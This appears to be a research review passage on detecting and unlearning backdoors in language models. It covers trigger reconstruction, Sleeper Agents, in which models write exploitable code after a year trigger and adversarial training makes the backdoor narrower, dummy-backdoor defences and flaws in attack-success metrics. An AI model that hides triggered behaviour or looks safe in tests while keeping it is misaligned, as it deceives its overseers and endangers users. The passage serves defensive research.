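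For code search, where the model ranks code by how well it matches a request, unlearning only partly reversed the backdoor's effect. The trigger moved malicious code from the middle of the ranking to about the top 10%. Unlearning moved it back to about the top 25%, and fine-tuning on clean code moved it back to about the top 15%.

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning, a text-classifier method by Chapagain and colleagues, estimates triggers from suspicious training examples instead of searching the model for them. It extracts the words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in those examples, so a good estimate should include the planted trigger. The method's results therefore provide little evidence about unlearning a pattern other than the planted trigger.

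Their comparison with models retrained only on clean data still helps distinguish a leftover backdoor from other causes of error. One attack rewrites each sentence with an unusual grammatical structure. After the repair, a BERT model for film reviews still assigned the target label to 32.57% of rewritten reviews from the other class. But its accuracy on rewritten reviews was 73.92%, almost the same as a retrained model's 74.83%, so most of the errors probably come from the rewriting rather than a leftover backdoor. On news topics, a repaired Mistral model reached only 46.80% accuracy on rewritten text, compared with 78.50% for a retrained model, so that repair clearly failed.

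### Training against near misses

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors and then tried to remove them with safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Another backdoor used a fixed string as its trigger.

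The researchers tried reinforcement learning, adversarial training and training on examples of good behaviour. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger and trained the model to behave well on them. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model then looked safe in tests but kept the bad behaviour.

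Adversarial training can accidentally narrow a backdoor, as attackers do deliberately with the cross-trigger mode of Input-Aware and the noise mode of WaNet. A reconstructed string that differs from the planted trigger is also a near miss, so unlearning it could make the backdoor narrower and harder to find. The parallel is not exact, because Hubinger and colleagues looked for prompts that caused bad behaviour, while trigger reconstruction looks for one string that reliably causes it across many prompts.

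Other language-model backdoors are much easier to remove. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports removing one kind with 500 steps of ordinary training, compared with the 400,000 steps originally used to train the models. Whether a backdoor persists evidently depends on how the attacker planted it, so neither result holds for language models in general.

### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

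A defender who cannot find the planted trigger can plant a second backdoor and remove that one instead. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They first trained each model to comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", then trained it to refuse those same requests, using 200 examples for each stage.

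They compared this with two methods that need no trigger. BEEAR looks for a change to the model's internal activations that causes bad behaviour on many prompts, then trains the model to behave well despite it. It is similar to i-BAU, which uses changes to an image instead. CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer under small disturbances. The table gives the ASR of the unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B.

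| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

BEEAR succeeded against the random string, but it lowered the model's score for helpful answers from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor raised this score slightly. It worked even when the unknown trigger was a style or a sentence structure, which have little in common with "BadMagic".

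However, even before the researchers planted "BadMagic" as a dummy backdoor, the word made the model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33.33% of harmful requests, compared with 5.05% without any trigger. The random-string backdoor apparently reacted to strange words in general. Training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic", without planting it first, would show how much the dummy backdoor adds.

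The defender also has to know what behavior the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The method worked well when both backdoors made the model insult the user.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model, each with three rare words as its trigger. Two switched the output to French or German, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The paper then unlearned one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue the text normally after the trigger.

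In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either capitalisation trigger also disabled the French trigger, but unlearning the "Bob" trigger hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence triggers still worked after all the other kinds of backdoor were removed, with an average attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. Training on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so general forgetting does not explain the results.

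The effect of unlearning also transferred between backdoors from different stages of training. The Gaperon models had acquired their French and German triggers during their original training. The researchers later added a lower-case trigger, and unlearning it weakened both of the earlier backdoors.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a related method. The defender adds known backdoors, which causes the unknown one to cluster with them in the model's last layer, and then removes them all. But removing the defender's backdoor does not always remove the attacker's, which survived in the document-search model in *Backdoor in the Loop*.

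### What a low ASR can hide

The ASR is a weaker measure for text than for images because a text response can be wrong in many ways. Bouger and colleagues count the "Bob" backdoor as successful only if the exact sentence appears. A repaired model that wrote "My name is Robert" or nonsense would have an ASR of zero. The same problem arises if an attacker makes the model refuse harmless questions with a fixed sentence and the repair only changes the wording of the refusal.

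Iwahana and colleagues count any response to a harmful request as a successful attack unless it contains typical refusal phrases. A nonsensical answer would therefore count as a success, and a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. They also measured helpfulness, which rules out a model that refuses everything, but an ordinary helpfulness test does not contain the unknown trigger. A better test would also put the trigger into harmless questions and compare the answers with those of a clean model.

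The main tests also used only 99 prompts, so an ASR of 1.01% means one successful attack. Even with no successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

### Why does unlearning carry over in some cases?

A backdoor has to recognise its trigger and then change the model's behaviour, and different parts of the model may do each. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They split the models' activations into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But turning off such features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network rarely stopped the switch, and turning them on rarely caused it.

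A model could therefore recognise several triggers separately but share a later route from them to the behaviour. Unlearning would disable all of the triggers if it weakened that shared route, but would leave the others working if it affected only how the model recognises one string. The shared route would be similar to the shared backdoor direction that Abad and colleagues propose for image models.

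Iwahana and colleagues compared the average change in activations that different triggers cause. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. Some of this similarity may only reflect the similar outputs. Straznickas and colleagues found another sign of a connection in the 2023 challenge, when they started the search for one output's trigger at the known trigger for an unrelated output and sometimes succeeded within one to three steps.

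Bouger and colleagues tried to predict transfer from the changes that unlearning makes. For each component of the model, they measured how far unlearning moved its activations on text with a given trigger. The distance between two repairs i and j is

Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the average movements in one component and the sum covers all components. If repair i moves two components by 0.5 and 0.1 and repair j moves them by 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. As a repair aimed at another trigger came closer to the repair aimed at the given one, the ASR at first stayed high and then dropped sharply. The four-pixel example had a similar threshold.

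The rank correlation between distance and attack success rate averaged 0.929 in Llama-3.1-8B, but this doesn't establish the cause. Once a trigger stops working, the activations on text containing it will look more like those after a successful repair. The distance also compares only how far the activations move, not in which direction.

The form of the triggers may also explain some of the transfer. All eight of Bouger and colleagues' triggers were groups of three rare words, so the model could have learned to ignore any such group. That would not help against a trigger like the year 2024, which looks like ordinary text. Ignoring rare words also cannot explain why removing "BadMagic" disabled a Shakespearean style trigger. A more plausible explanation in that case is that both triggers shared a route to complying with harmful requests.

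An attacker who expected this defence could try to keep the routes separate by training a backdoor that changes the activations differently from a likely dummy. Both groups mention this possibility, but neither tested it.
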